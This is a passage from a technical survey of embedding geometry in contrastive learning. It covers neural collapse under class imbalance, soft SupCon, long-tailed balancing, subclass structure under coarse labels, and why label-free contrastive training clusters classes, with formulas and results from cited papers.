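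Exchanging two classes of equal size leaves the loss unchanged. Because the solution is unique, both classes must have the same cosine with any third class. The birds, cars and planes therefore form an isosceles triangle.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 2,100 images of birds, 450 of cars and 450 of planes from CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-50 with a two-dimensional output. After 200 epochs, the cosine between the birds and either rare class was −0.9264 (computed value −0.9261), and the cosine between the two rare classes was 0.7165 (computed value 0.7153). The rare classes were therefore 44 degrees apart, whereas classes of equal size would be 120 degrees apart. With 2,700 images of birds and 150 in each rare class, cars and planes merged at a point exactly opposite the birds, which matched the calculation.

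Once two classes, such as cars and planes, have merged, no classifier fitted to the embeddings can separate them, even though their training labels still differ.

The result changes if the network cannot output negative numbers, because the cosine between any two outputs is then at least 0. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in this case the best class means are mutually perpendicular regardless of class sizes, provided the space has at least as many dimensions as there are classes.

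### The imbalance at which classes merge

Nguyen and colleagues prove that if one class has more than 92.9% of the images and any number of other classes share the rest equally, those rare classes merge. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the rare classes merged at 90% in their experiment.

The exact threshold for three classes follows from the bound. Suppose cars and planes start at the same point, opposite the birds, and each moves a small angle $\varphi$ in opposite directions. Each one's cosine with the birds rises by about $\varphi^2/2$, while the cosine between cars and planes falls by about $2\varphi^2$, four times as much. The two rare classes therefore stay merged only if the loss is at least four times as sensitive to their cosine with the birds as to the cosine between them.

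This happens once the birds make up about 75% of the images (six birds for every car) if negatives come only from other classes, the choice that reproduces the published cosines. The threshold rises to about 90% (eighteen birds for every car) if negatives also come from the image's own class.

These figures are for temperature 1. Most contrastive training uses a much lower temperature, at which moderate imbalance distorts the simplex but does not merge its corners. At temperature 0.1, repulsion acts mainly between the nearest classes, so two rare classes repel each other strongly when they come close. If negatives come only from other classes, the same calculation now puts the threshold above 99.99%. At shares of 70%, 15% and 15%, the rare classes are about 111 degrees apart instead of 44.

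### Pair weights as target distances

Some contrastive losses avoid this distortion. The weighted InfoNCE loss of Vock and colleagues, which gives each pair of examples a weight $w_{ij}$, shows why. For each example, the weights, scaled to add up to 1, form a probability distribution over the other examples, and the softmax of the similarities forms another. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two, so it is smallest when they are equal.

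With positive weights, enough examples and targets that fit into the space, this condition becomes

$$\cos(z_i,z_j)=1-\tau d_{ij},\qquad d_{ij}=-\log w_{ij}.$$

The weight on each pair of examples sets a target distance between them, which is zero for a weight of 1 and larger for smaller weights. A set of points with all of those distances may not exist, and determining whether one does is called the distance geometry problem.

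Sometimes no set of embeddings can meet the targets. One method for images with numerical labels, y-Aware contrastive learning, derives its weights from the ordinary distance between labels but compares embeddings by cosine. If the label is the stroke thickness of a handwritten digit, the targets lie along a straight line, while the embeddings lie on a sphere. Vock and colleagues prove that the embeddings cannot meet these targets unless the labels also lie on a hypersphere. When they used ordinary distance for the embeddings too, a small network largely recovered the line, with an $r^2$ of 0.85 after the best rotation and shift.

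In another experiment, Vock and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 with three sets of targets. One set was equidistant, and the other two came from language models' embeddings of the class names. Each network's training embeddings matched its own targets better than they matched the other two sets. The language-model targets, which place related names close together, did not improve classification. A linear classifier correctly identified 79.7% of test images with the equidistant targets, and 78.4% and 73.4% with the other two.

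### SupCon and its soft variant

SupCon gives pairs from the same class a weight of 1 and all other pairs a weight of 0. A weight of 0 sets a target distance of $-\log 0$, which is infinite, so no points on a sphere can meet it. The optimum is therefore a compromise, and it depends on class sizes because they determine how many pairs pull points together and how many push them apart.

Vock and colleagues prove that this optimum is unique up to rotation and reflection if there are at least as many dimensions as classes. Every class collapses to a point. Within a single dataset, the cosine between two class means depends only on the sizes of those two classes, so two pairs of classes with matching sizes have the same cosine. Changing the size of another class can alter both cosines.

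At low temperature, almost all of the probability for an image goes to its own class, and the push between two classes becomes roughly proportional to the sum of their sizes. If three classes hold 70%, 15% and 15% of the images and the temperature is 0.1, the two rare classes end up about 116 degrees apart, and each is about 122 degrees from the common class.

Soft SupCon replaces the weight of 0 with a small positive number $\varepsilon$, which makes every target distance finite. At the optimum, any two classes have the cosine

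$$\beta=1+\tau\ln\varepsilon.$$

Class sizes do not appear in this formula. If the points can meet every target exactly, no target has to be traded off against another, so the number of pairs that share a target does not matter.

For a regular simplex centred on the origin, $\beta$ must equal $-1/(K-1)$. Solving for the temperature gives

$$\tau^*=\frac{K}{(K-1)\,(-\ln\varepsilon)}.$$

With ten classes and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is $1.111/4.605\approx0.241$.

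| Temperature | Cosine between classes | Angle | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.770 | 40° | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.539 | 57° | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.079 | 85° | 1.36 |
| 0.241 | −0.111 | 96° | 1.49 |

The classes are equidistant in every row, so temperature changes only the size of the simplex and how far its centre lies from the origin. Above a temperature of 0.241, the formula gives cosines below $-1/9$ between classes. Ten classes cannot all have pairwise cosines that low, so the guarantee no longer applies.

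The May 2026 preprint by Vock and colleagues inverts the fraction to $(K-1)/(-K\ln\varepsilon)$. For ten classes and $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is 0.195, and their formula for $\beta$ then gives a cosine of 0.1 instead of −0.111. The slip also affects a simulation in which they optimised free points for ten classes, with sizes ranging from equal to 1:2:…:10. They report that SupCon's cosines varied with class size while soft SupCon's stayed at −0.111. That uniform spacing agrees with the theory, but the stated settings, $\varepsilon=e^{-1}$ and temperature 0.9, should give a cosine of 0.1.

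### Long-tailed photographs

Many photo collections have a few common classes and a long tail of rare ones. *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning Under Long-Tailed Data* (Jeong, Sohn and Lee, 2026) examined how to keep the simplex in such data without switching to soft pair weights.

An existing remedy, balanced contrastive learning, averages the terms for each class in the denominator of the loss, so that a class of a thousand birds counts as much as a class of ten cars. Jeong and colleagues prove that this does not make the regular simplex optimal, contrary to what the method's developers argued in 2022. The earlier proof relied on a lower bound that the loss cannot reach when class sizes differ.

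The reason is that the forces between classes are still unequal. In a regular simplex, a class is in equilibrium only if all other classes push on it equally hard. The balanced loss balances the negatives for each image but then sums over all images, so the push between two classes is still proportional to the sum of their sizes, and larger classes push harder. Jeong and colleagues fix this by averaging the loss within each class and then across classes. Their proof that the simplex is now optimal assumes that every batch contains all classes and that the temperature is 1.

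When networks were trained on three ImageNet classes with sizes in the ratio 1000:10:1, only the fully balanced loss produced a regular simplex. ResNet-50 networks were also trained on ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 classes of between 5 and 1,280 images each. For these networks, the contrastive loss was added to a classification loss that already corrected for class frequency. The table gives the variance within classes and the accuracy on test images. Common classes have more than 100 training images, and rare ones have fewer than 20.

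| Contrastive loss | Variance, common classes | Variance, rare classes | Accuracy, rare classes | Accuracy, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 0.189 | 0.357 | 36.1% | 55.8% |
| Balanced | 0.167 | 0.362 | 36.2% | 56.0% |
| Fully balanced | 0.196 | 0.339 | 37.5% | 56.6% |

The rare classes form looser clusters under all three losses. In SupCon and the balanced loss, the penalty on a class's variance is roughly proportional to the class's size, so common classes contract more strongly. Full balancing makes the penalty nearly equal across classes, but this only partly reduces the difference in variance. Equal variance is also not enough for good accuracy. One variant kept the new averaging but dropped SupCon's averaging over matching images. Its variance was nearly the same in common and rare classes, about 0.60, but its accuracy was the lowest of the variants, at 55.4%.

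The gains in accuracy are small, and they may not come from the simplex. On iNaturalist, which has 8,142 species, full balancing raised accuracy from 71.3% to 72.2%, a slightly larger gain than on ImageNet-LT. The contrastive embeddings had 1,024 dimensions on both datasets, which is enough for a simplex with a corner for each of ImageNet-LT's 1,000 classes but far too few for one with 8,142 corners. Giving rare classes more weight during training could explain the improvement without any simplex.

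### Four classes in a plane

A plane can hold only three equidistant classes. The best arrangement for four equal classes is a square, where each class has two neighbours at 90 degrees and one class opposite at 180 degrees.

As in the earlier example of cats, dogs, lorries and ships, the loss does not determine which classes are neighbours. The loss is the same whichever of the other three classes is opposite the cats.

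Vock and colleagues trained small networks on the ten digits of MNIST, using soft weights and ordinary distances, and varied the number of output dimensions. The match with a regular simplex improved as they added dimensions, with a sharp transition at nine, the smallest number that allows ten equidistant points. At nine dimensions, the $r^2$ after alignment was about 0.9.

### Between d+2 and 2d classes

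The square is one of the arrangements that *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) works out for $d+2$ to $2d$ classes in $d$ dimensions. In this range, an older theorem by Rankin shows that at least one pair of classes must have a cosine of 0 or more, but no pair needs to exceed 0. One way to achieve this is to place classes in both directions along the coordinate axes, at $\pm e_1,\dots,\pm e_d$. The full set of $2d$ points is called an orthoplex, a square in two dimensions and an octahedron in three.

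Alcala and colleagues study cross-entropy with equal class sizes, treating the embeddings and classifier weights as free unit vectors. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the best arrangements are exactly those in which all classes are at least 90 degrees apart. Each class still collapses to a point, which coincides with the class's weight vector.

The condition allows more than one shape. Six classes in four dimensions can form a tetrahedron plus a pair of opposite points at right angles to it, with angles of 90, 109.5 and 180 degrees between classes. They can also form two equilateral triangles in perpendicular planes, with angles of 90 and 120 degrees.

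Alcala and colleagues prove that, among the arrangements with no angle below 90 degrees, a single large simplex combined with opposite pairs has the lowest loss at low temperatures. At high temperatures, several simplices of nearly equal size have the lowest loss. For six classes in four dimensions, comparing the two losses directly puts the change at a temperature of about 0.51. At a temperature of 0.1, two of the six classes would therefore be exactly opposite each other and the other four would form a tetrahedron, even if all six had the same number of images. Any two classes could be the opposite pair, so 15 groupings have equal loss.

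In a high-dimensional space, exceeding $d+1$ classes reduces the angle between nearest neighbours only slightly at first. In 512 dimensions, 513 classes can all be 90.1 degrees apart, and up to 1,024 classes can keep at least 90 degrees between every pair. Beyond $2d$ classes, some pairs must be closer than a right angle. Five classes in the plane, for example, are best placed at the corners of a regular pentagon, where neighbours are 72 degrees apart. The 8,142 species of iNaturalist in 1,024 dimensions far exceed the $2d$ limit, as do the vocabularies of most language models.

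## Coarse labels: what survives inside a class cluster

A network trained only to tell animals from vehicles is given no labels that separate cats from dogs. If each labelled class collapses to a point, every cat and every dog gets the same final embedding, and no classifier fitted to those embeddings can tell them apart. In real networks, the collapse is usually incomplete. Small differences remain inside a class cluster, and they can follow the finer categories closely enough to recover those categories from the embeddings.

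### Ten classes recovered from five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until it converged. By the usual measures, the network showed neural collapse, with five tight clusters near the corners of a regular simplex. Inside each cluster, however, images from the same original class were on average closer together than images from different original classes, such as an airplane and a dog.

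Yang and colleagues recovered the original classes by flattening each cluster onto a plane with t-SNE, a plotting algorithm like UMAP, and splitting it into two groups with a standard clustering algorithm. They then fitted a linear probe to the full embeddings, using the ten groups as labels. The probe's predictions matched the original classes on more than 93% of test images, about the same accuracy as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. They needed the true labels to match groups to class names, and they kept the best matching, but this cannot explain the result because a random split of each pair would score about 50% under any matching.

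The ten clusters appeared early in training and later collapsed into five, but the subclusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs. Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, randomly splitting each class into two labels. The embeddings first formed ten clusters rather than twenty, and a trace of the ten remained at the end.

A cluster can look collapsed and still keep its subclasses separable, because collapse is measured by the variance within classes relative to the variance between them, while a classifier only needs a gap between subclasses that is large relative to their scatter. Suppose animals lie at 1 and vehicles at −1 on one axis. On a second axis, cats lie at 0.01 and dogs at −0.01, with a scatter of 0.001. The variance within the animal class is about 0.0001, compared with 1 between the classes, yet the gap between cats and dogs is twenty times the scatter. The standard measure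 of within-class collapse excludes the second axis, because it counts only variance in directions along which the class means differ.

### Related and unrelated subclasses

Airplanes and dogs are a favourable case. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) suggest in *Probing clustering in neural network representations* that, because the two have little in common visually, a network that must give them the same label may do best to learn features for each and then combine them. Cats and dogs, by contrast, share fur, eyes and four legs, which might be enough for the label "animal".

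Yang and colleagues found the expected difference on CIFAR-100, whose classes come in twenty official groups of five. In a ResNet-18 trained on the twenty group labels, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but lay apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs overlapped with lobsters. When Yang and colleagues formed the twenty groups at random instead, the network separated the classes within each group much better.

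Nguyen and Kornblith ran a similar comparison on 13 groups of four ImageNet classes each. With natural groups, clusters in the embeddings matched the subclasses only weakly, and regrouping the classes at random improved the match greatly. Across training runs that differed only in random seed, the clusters matched the subclasses about equally well but mostly put different images together. The structure inside a class is therefore much less reproducible than the simplex formed by the classes.

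Two theoretical models give opposite predictions. Yang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained on four groups of points that share two labels, keeps all four groups apart. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) finds that a network trained on coarse labels almost loses the ability to detect subclass features. The models differ in what the subclasses share. In the first, the centres of the four groups are at right angles, so groups with the same label have nothing in common. In the second, all subclasses of a class share a common feature. The network learns this feature much more strongly than any subclass's own feature because it appears far more often in the training data.

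The architecture matters too: Yang and colleagues saw subclusters in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG.

### Animals and vehicles under SupCon

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, tested the animal and vehicle case. They trained a network with SupCon on CIFAR-10 using only those two labels, then fitted a linear probe for the ten original classes. The probe was right 51.8% of the time. If each label's images had collapsed to a single point, the probe could have named only one class per point and scored at most 20%, so some detail had survived. But a probe on a network trained with InfoNCE and no labels reached 77.6%.

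To keep more detail, Chen and colleagues add a repulsion within each class. Their loss is $(1-\alpha)L_{\sup}+\alpha L_{\mathrm{cNCE}}$, where $L_{\sup}$ is a variant of SupCon and

$$L_{\mathrm{cNCE}}=-\log\frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_i'/\tau)}{\sum_{j\in P_i}\exp(z_i^\top z_j/\tau)}.$$

Here $z_i'$ is the embedding of an altered copy of image $i$, such as a crop, and $P_i$ contains the other images with the same label. The added term pulls the two copies together and pushes images of the same class apart. For two classes, Chen and colleagues prove that, over a range of $\alpha$ starting at 2/3, splitting each class between two points gives a lower loss than either full collapse or an even spread over the sphere.

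Repulsion alone does not separate cats from dogs within the animal class, because swapping a cat and a dog leaves the loss unchanged, just as swapping whole classes does. The class can therefore be well spread out with its cats and dogs mixed together. Altered copies help keep cats near cats, because crops of two similar cats often look alike, and a network that responds similarly to similar crops will place both cats close together. Without the altered copies, accuracy fell by 35.4 percentage points.

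Chen and colleagues also append the embedding of an autoencoder trained to preserve differences within each class. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes for the fine classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 (2 coarse labels) | CIFAR-100 (20) | MNIST (2) | TinyImageNet (67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 51.8% | 56.1% | 95.4% | 43.9% |
| With repulsion within classes | 77.1% | 58.7% | 98.5% | 45.8% |
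| With repulsion and autoencoder | 79.1% | 65.0% | 99.0% | 49.6% |
| InfoNCE, no labels | 77.6% | 60.5% | 98.4% | 44.9% |

Across five datasets, including an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, the full method gained an average of 11.1 points over SupCon. Much of that came from CIFAR-10, and the average gain on the other four was 7.0 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger gain on CIFAR-10 to its having fewer coarse labels, since a network collapses more easily with two classes than with twenty. On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement came from the autoencoder, which adds information alongside the contrastive embedding without changing its geometry.

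An earlier paper on the same loss, *The Details Matter* (2022), looked at subclasses of unequal size. In a plot of CIFAR-100 embeddings, images from common subclasses formed tight clusters, while those from rare subclasses were scattered.

### From one point per class to one point per example

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out the best arrangement for a simpler mixture, $(1-\alpha)L_{\sup}+\alpha L_{\mathrm{self}}$. The supervised part pulls together different images of the same class, while the self-supervised part pulls together only copies of the same image. Both also push each image away from all the others, including those of the same class.

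If embeddings are free points, the supervised part alone gives a regular simplex with one corner per class, and the self-supervised part alone gives one with a corner per example. Lee and colleagues prove that every mixture has its optimum on a single path between these two simplices. For $m$ classes of $n$ examples, in a space of at least $mn-1$ dimensions, the cosines along the path are

$$s=1-\delta^2\frac{mn}{mn-1},\qquad t=-\frac{1}{m-1}+\delta^2\frac{m(n-1)}{(m-1)(mn-1)},$$

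where $s$ applies to two examples of the same class, $t$ to two examples of different classes, and $\delta$ runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a cat and a dog are labelled "animal", and a car and a lorry are labelled "vehicle". With $m=n=2$, the cosine is $s=1-\tfrac43\delta^2$ between two examples in the same class and $t=-1+\tfrac23\delta^2$ between examples in different classes. At $\delta=0$, the cat and the dog coincide, and the two vehicles coincide at the opposite point. At $\delta=1$, both cosines are $-\tfrac13$ and the four examples form a regular tetrahedron.

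The mixture determines where on this path the optimum lies. In the simplest version of the theory, each image has a single view that serves as its own match. Substituting the two cosines into the loss and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$1-\alpha=\frac{e^{s/\tau}-e^{t/\tau}}{e^{1/\tau}+e^{s/\tau}+2e^{t/\tau}}.$$

The right-hand side is largest at $\delta=0$, where it equals $\tfrac12\tanh(1/\tau)$. If $1-\alpha$ is at least that large, the classes collapse completely. At $\tau=0.5$, this happens for any $\alpha$ up to about 0.518.

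| Self-supervised share $\alpha$ | Angle between cat and dog | Angle between cat and lorry |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.518 | 0° | 180° |
| 0.6 | 33° | 157° |
| 0.75 | 58° | 140° |
| 0.9 | 83° | 124° |
| 1 | 109.5° | 109.5° |

A small self-supervised share therefore has no effect on the optimum, and a share of 1 removes the effect of the labels. The threshold depends on temperature and the number of classes. For ten large classes, it is 0.549 at temperature 0.5 and 0.804 at temperature 0.9. With an equal mixture and the common temperature of 0.1, collapse is optimal only if there are more than about 22,000 classes.

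The formulas treat all examples of a class alike. If the animal class contained two cats and two dogs, the cats would be as far from each other at the optimum as from the dogs. As with the loss of Chen and colleagues, the mixture controls how far a class spreads, while the images and the network determine which members become neighbours.

Lee and colleagues object that repulsion restricted to a class can push its members too far apart. Used alone, the term $L_{\mathrm{cNCE}}$ has an optimum at $\delta^2=1.5$ in the four-example case. The cat and the dog then point in opposite directions, with both vehicles at right angles to them, so the cat is closer to the lorry than to the dog. This is a risk only when the term has a large weight, and Chen and colleagues report that their combined method also improved overall model quality.

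In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the variance within classes closely followed the theory as Lee and colleagues changed the mixture, temperature and batch size. They also trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and fitted probes for eleven other datasets. Average accuracy was 68.0% with the supervised part alone, 69.1% with an equal mixture and 63.1% with the self-supervised part alone. Training without labels came last here, although it had easily beaten SupCon on animals and vehicles. Training on a hundred specific labels probably preserves much more of what later tasks need than training on two broad ones.

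### The same concept at other layers

Contrastive training usually adds a projection head, a small network between the embedding and the loss, which engineers discard afterwards. Lee and colleagues measured variance after the head and probe accuracy before it. With the supervised part alone, the variance within classes was only 0.014 at the head's output, yet probes on the embeddings before the head reached 68% accuracy on new tasks.

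In *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on the twenty coarse labels of CIFAR-100 and compared linear probes fitted before and after the projection head.

| Training | Fine classes, before head | Fine classes, after head | Coarse classes, before head | Coarse classes, after head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
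| SupCon | 36.0% | 25.7% | 55.2% | 53.6% |
| Standard supervised | 33.7% | 29.7% | 53.1% | 53.2% |

The head made little difference to the coarse classes, but with SupCon it lowered the fine-class score by more than ten points. Xue and colleagues prove that a layer can keep a subclass feature that the next layer drops entirely. Their model is a small network in which each layer outputs zero for any signal below a threshold. For suitable starting weights, training shrinks the subclass signal in the second layer until it falls below the threshold. No gradient then flows back along that path, so the first layer's subclass weight stays where it is, although strong weight decay would still erase it.

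Deeper networks show a similar loss of detail. Parker (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most hidden layers, typically more in the later ones. In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), probes for other datasets became less accurate over the later layers of VGG-19 and ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) notes that accuracy on the training task rises over the same layers. The probes for other datasets tested unfamiliar classes, so they are only indirect evidence about subclasses.

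Later layers are sometimes better, however. Nguyen and Kornblith found the clearest subclass clusters at the first of VGG-16's three fully connected layers, but at the end of ResNet-50. In *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021), the top embedding layer beat the one below it at recognising new classes from five examples each. How tightly the new classes cluster in a layer may be a better guide than the layer's depth. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) found that this tightness was almost linearly related to probe accuracy.

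If a probe for cats and dogs fails at the last layer, the network may therefore still encode the distinction, either at an earlier layer or faintly at the last one. With cats at 0.01 and dogs at −0.01, as in the example above, a probe needs a weight of 100 to produce scores of 1 and −1, and the usual penalty on large weights can prevent that. Rescaling the embeddings so that every direction has the same variance removes this obstacle.

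A probe's failure at every layer is stronger evidence that the distinction is absent, especially if the same kind of probe succeeds on a network trained with the finer labels. The distinction may also disappear as training continues. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* presents preliminary evidence that collapse spreads backwards from the last layer, so a probe that works at an earlier layer halfway through training may fail there at the end.

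## Training without labels: why classes cluster anyway

Image networks trained without labels still place photographs of the same class near one another. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained such a network on CIFAR-10 and then fitted a linear probe using 100 labelled images per class. The probe correctly classified 86.3% of test images, compared with 10% for guessing. Since the network was trained without labels, the clusters must come from the loss, the images or the network itself.

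### Two views of each image

Self-supervised contrastive training creates matching pairs from unlabelled images. At each step, it takes a batch of images and makes two randomly altered versions of each, called views. SimCLR, a widely used method, makes each view by cropping part of the image and enlarging it, and may also mirror it, shift its colours, turn it grey or blur it. The InfoNCE loss then pulls the embeddings of an image's two views towards each other and pushes them away from the embeddings of all other images' views in the batch.

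The images that the loss pushes apart include members of the same class. In a batch of 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, each cat image appears with about 102 other cat images. The loss pushes it away from them just as it does from images of trucks, whereas SupCon would pull all the cat images together.

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola introduced the terms alignment and uniformity in 2020 and defined both as quantities to minimise. Alignment is the average squared distance between the embeddings of two views of the same image. Uniformity is $\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{-t\|z-z'\|^2}$ for random pairs of embeddings $z$ and $z'$ and a positive constant $t$, and it is lowest when the embeddings cover the unit hypersphere evenly. Wang and Isola proved that, with an unlimited number of negatives, InfoNCE is smallest when both quantities are at their minimum, provided the network can reach both minima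 at once.

Alignment and uniformity do not involve classes, and optimizing both does not guarantee that images of the same class cluster. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives a counterexample in which the two views of each image have the same embedding and the images lie at random positions on the sphere. Alignment and uniformity are then both optimal, but with enough images a classifier does barely better than guessing.

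### What same-class repulsion costs

Luthra, Yang and Galanti approach the puzzle by asking how much the loss would change if images of the same class did not repel each other. They use a slight variant of InfoNCE that leaves the matching pair out of the denominator. For image $i$ at temperature 1, it is

$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_+}}{\sum_{j\neq i}e^{s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_+$ is the cosine similarity between the image's two views and $s_{ij}$ is its similarity to image $j$. They compare this with a negatives-only supervised loss, NSCL, whose denominator also leaves out every image of the same class as $i$. NSCL uses labels only to decide which repulsions to drop. It does not pull two different cats together.

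The difference between the two losses for one image is $\log(1+P/Q)$, where $P$ is the sum of $e^{s_{ij}}$ over the other images of its class and $Q$ is the sum over all other classes. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so each term lies between $1/e$ and $e$. With $C$ classes of $n$ images, $P$ has fewer than $n$ terms and $Q$ has $(C-1)n$, so $P/Q$ is at most $e^2/(C-1)$. Averaging over images gives the theorem:

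$$0\;\le\;L_{\text{label-free}}-L_{\mathrm{NSCL}}\;\le\;\log\Big(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\Big).$$

The bound is $\log(1+7.39/9)\approx0.60$ for ten classes and about 0.007 for a thousand. The proof requires no assumptions about the images, the alterations or the network.

At temperature 1, the label-free loss is only about 1 lower for the best possible arrangement of embeddings than when they all sit at a single point. A gap of 0.60 is therefore large, while 0.007 is negligible.

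A lower temperature weakens the bound drastically, because dividing the cosines by $\tau$ turns $e^2$ into $e^{2/\tau}$.

| Classes | Bound at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.96 | 17.8 |
| 100 | 0.072 | 0.44 | 15.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.053 | 13.1 |

At the common temperature of 0.1, the theorem guarantees almost nothing, even for a thousand classes. The actual gap may be much smaller than the bound, which assumes that an image's embedding is identical to those of all other images in its class and opposite to those of images in other classes.

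Luthra, Yang and Galanti also prove that if embeddings are free points in a space of at least $C-1$ dimensions, then at the optimum of NSCL every class collapses to a point and these points form a regular simplex. Cat images come together without attracting one another because the same images repel them all, so the same position is best for each.

### The two losses in practice

Luthra, Yang and Galanti trained wide ResNet-50 networks with SimCLR and the label-free loss, and computed both that loss and NSCL during training. The label-free loss stayed above NSCL and within the bound. The gap widened slightly during training but was smaller for datasets with more classes. When they trained networks on random subsets of the classes, the gap also shrank as the number of classes grew, much as the bound predicts.

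Other networks trained directly on NSCL reached an NSCL loss fairly close to that of the label-free networks, but test accuracy differed more. The table gives results for linear probes and nearest-class-mean classifiers, both fitted to 100 labelled images per class.

| Training loss | Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | Linear probe | 86.3% | 61.7% | 72.9% |
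| Label-free | Nearest mean | 85.3% | 57.3% | 69.0% |
| NSCL | Linear probe | 95.6% | 73.7% | 81.3% |
| NSCL | Nearest mean | 95.7% | 70.8% | 79.8% |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, so the bound at temperature 1 is only 0.072, yet the probes differ by 12 percentage points. Luthra, Yang and Galanti acknowledge this limitation, that two losses can be almost equal and still lead to noticeably different embeddings.

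### Loose clusters that are easy to separate

The label-free networks classify well from few examples even though their clusters are loose. Two measures of tightness explain how this is possible. For classes $i$ and $j$ with means $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$, they are

$$V_{ij}=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2},\qquad \tilde V_{ij}=\frac{\sigma_{ij}^2}{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the average squared distance of class $i$'s embeddings from their mean, and $\sigma_{ij}^2$ is the variance of those embeddings along the line through the means of classes $i$ and $j$. $V$ is the class-distance-normalised variance, and $\tilde V$ is its directional form.

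Suppose the cat and dog means are 1 apart in a 400-dimensional space, and each class has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. The overall variance is $400\times0.01=4$, so $V=4$, and a typical cat is 2 away from the cat mean, twice the distance between the means. But $\tilde V$ is only 0.01. A cat is closer to the dog mean only if it lies more than 0.5, or five standard deviations, from the cat mean in the direction of the dog mean. If the scatter is normal, this happens less than once in a million times. The other 399 directions add equally to the cat's squared distance from both means, so they do not affect which mean is closer.

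They do matter when the classifier has to estimate the means from a few examples. With one labelled cat and one labelled dog, the classifier would mislabel about 9% of images. With ten of each, the errors in the estimated means largely average out, and the error rate is well below 0.1%.

Luthra, Yang and Galanti prove a general version. For $C'$ classes and $m\ge10$ labelled examples of each, the nearest-mean classifier's error is at most

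$$(C'-1)\Big[14\,\tilde V+\frac{28.5}{m}\,V\Big],$$

with both measures averaged over pairs of classes. More examples reduce the contribution of the overall variance but not that of the directional variance. In their experiments, label-free training lowered $V$ only modestly and $\tilde V$ by about a factor of ten, while NSCL lowered both substantially. The bound itself is weak. Even an optimised version with 500 examples per class guaranteed only an error below 45% for two classes, where guessing gives 50%.

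*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) reduces the factor of 14 to 4 and proves that no smaller factor works without further assumptions about the scatter. It also measures directional and overall variance for four training methods over 1,000 epochs on mini-ImageNet. Directional variance fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.13, while overall variance fell much less and sometimes rose for a while.

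One of the four methods, MAE, trains a network to reconstruct hidden parts of an image and does not push different images apart. Classes can therefore become narrow along the lines between their means without any contrastive loss, so a theorem about same-class repulsion cannot fully explain the narrowing.

### Perpendicular axes for unrelated properties

Small directional variance also constrains the angles between the axes of different properties. Suppose every image has a colour and a shape, and the two are independent. If the axis from red to blue pointed partly along the axis from square to circle, squares of different colours would spread out along the shape axis and increase $\tilde V$ for shape. So if $\tilde V$ is small, the two axes must be nearly perpendicular.

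Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti consider two independent properties, each with two equally common values, where the distance between the two values' means is the same for both properties. They prove that the cosine between the properties' axes is at most $2\sqrt{\tilde V}$ in absolute value, where $\tilde V$ is the directional variance. A directional variance of 0.01 therefore limits the cosine to 0.2, which puts the axes at least 78 degrees apart. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 without labels on artificial images that varied independently in colour, background, shape and size. The axes of different properties were substantially aligned at the start of training, but their cosines soon fell to nearly zero. The bound limits the angle between two axes but not the direction of the pair as a whole.

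### Similar embeddings, different weights

The loss theorem does not establish whether a label-free network and an NSCL network develop similar embeddings. In *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights, with the same batches and alterations, so that only the loss differed.

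Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two networks' embeddings are. It centres each network's table of cosine similarities between images, then computes the cosine between the two centred tables. CKA is 1 if the centred tables match up to scale, and rotating either network's embeddings does not change it. After 1,000 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, CKA was 0.87 between the label-free and NSCL networks and 0.043 between the label-free and SupCon networks.

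The weights diverged much more than the embeddings. In a three-dimensional projection of the weights of two CIFAR-100 networks, the changes from their common starting point were 85.7 degrees apart, while the corresponding movements of one class's average embedding were 27.8 degrees apart.

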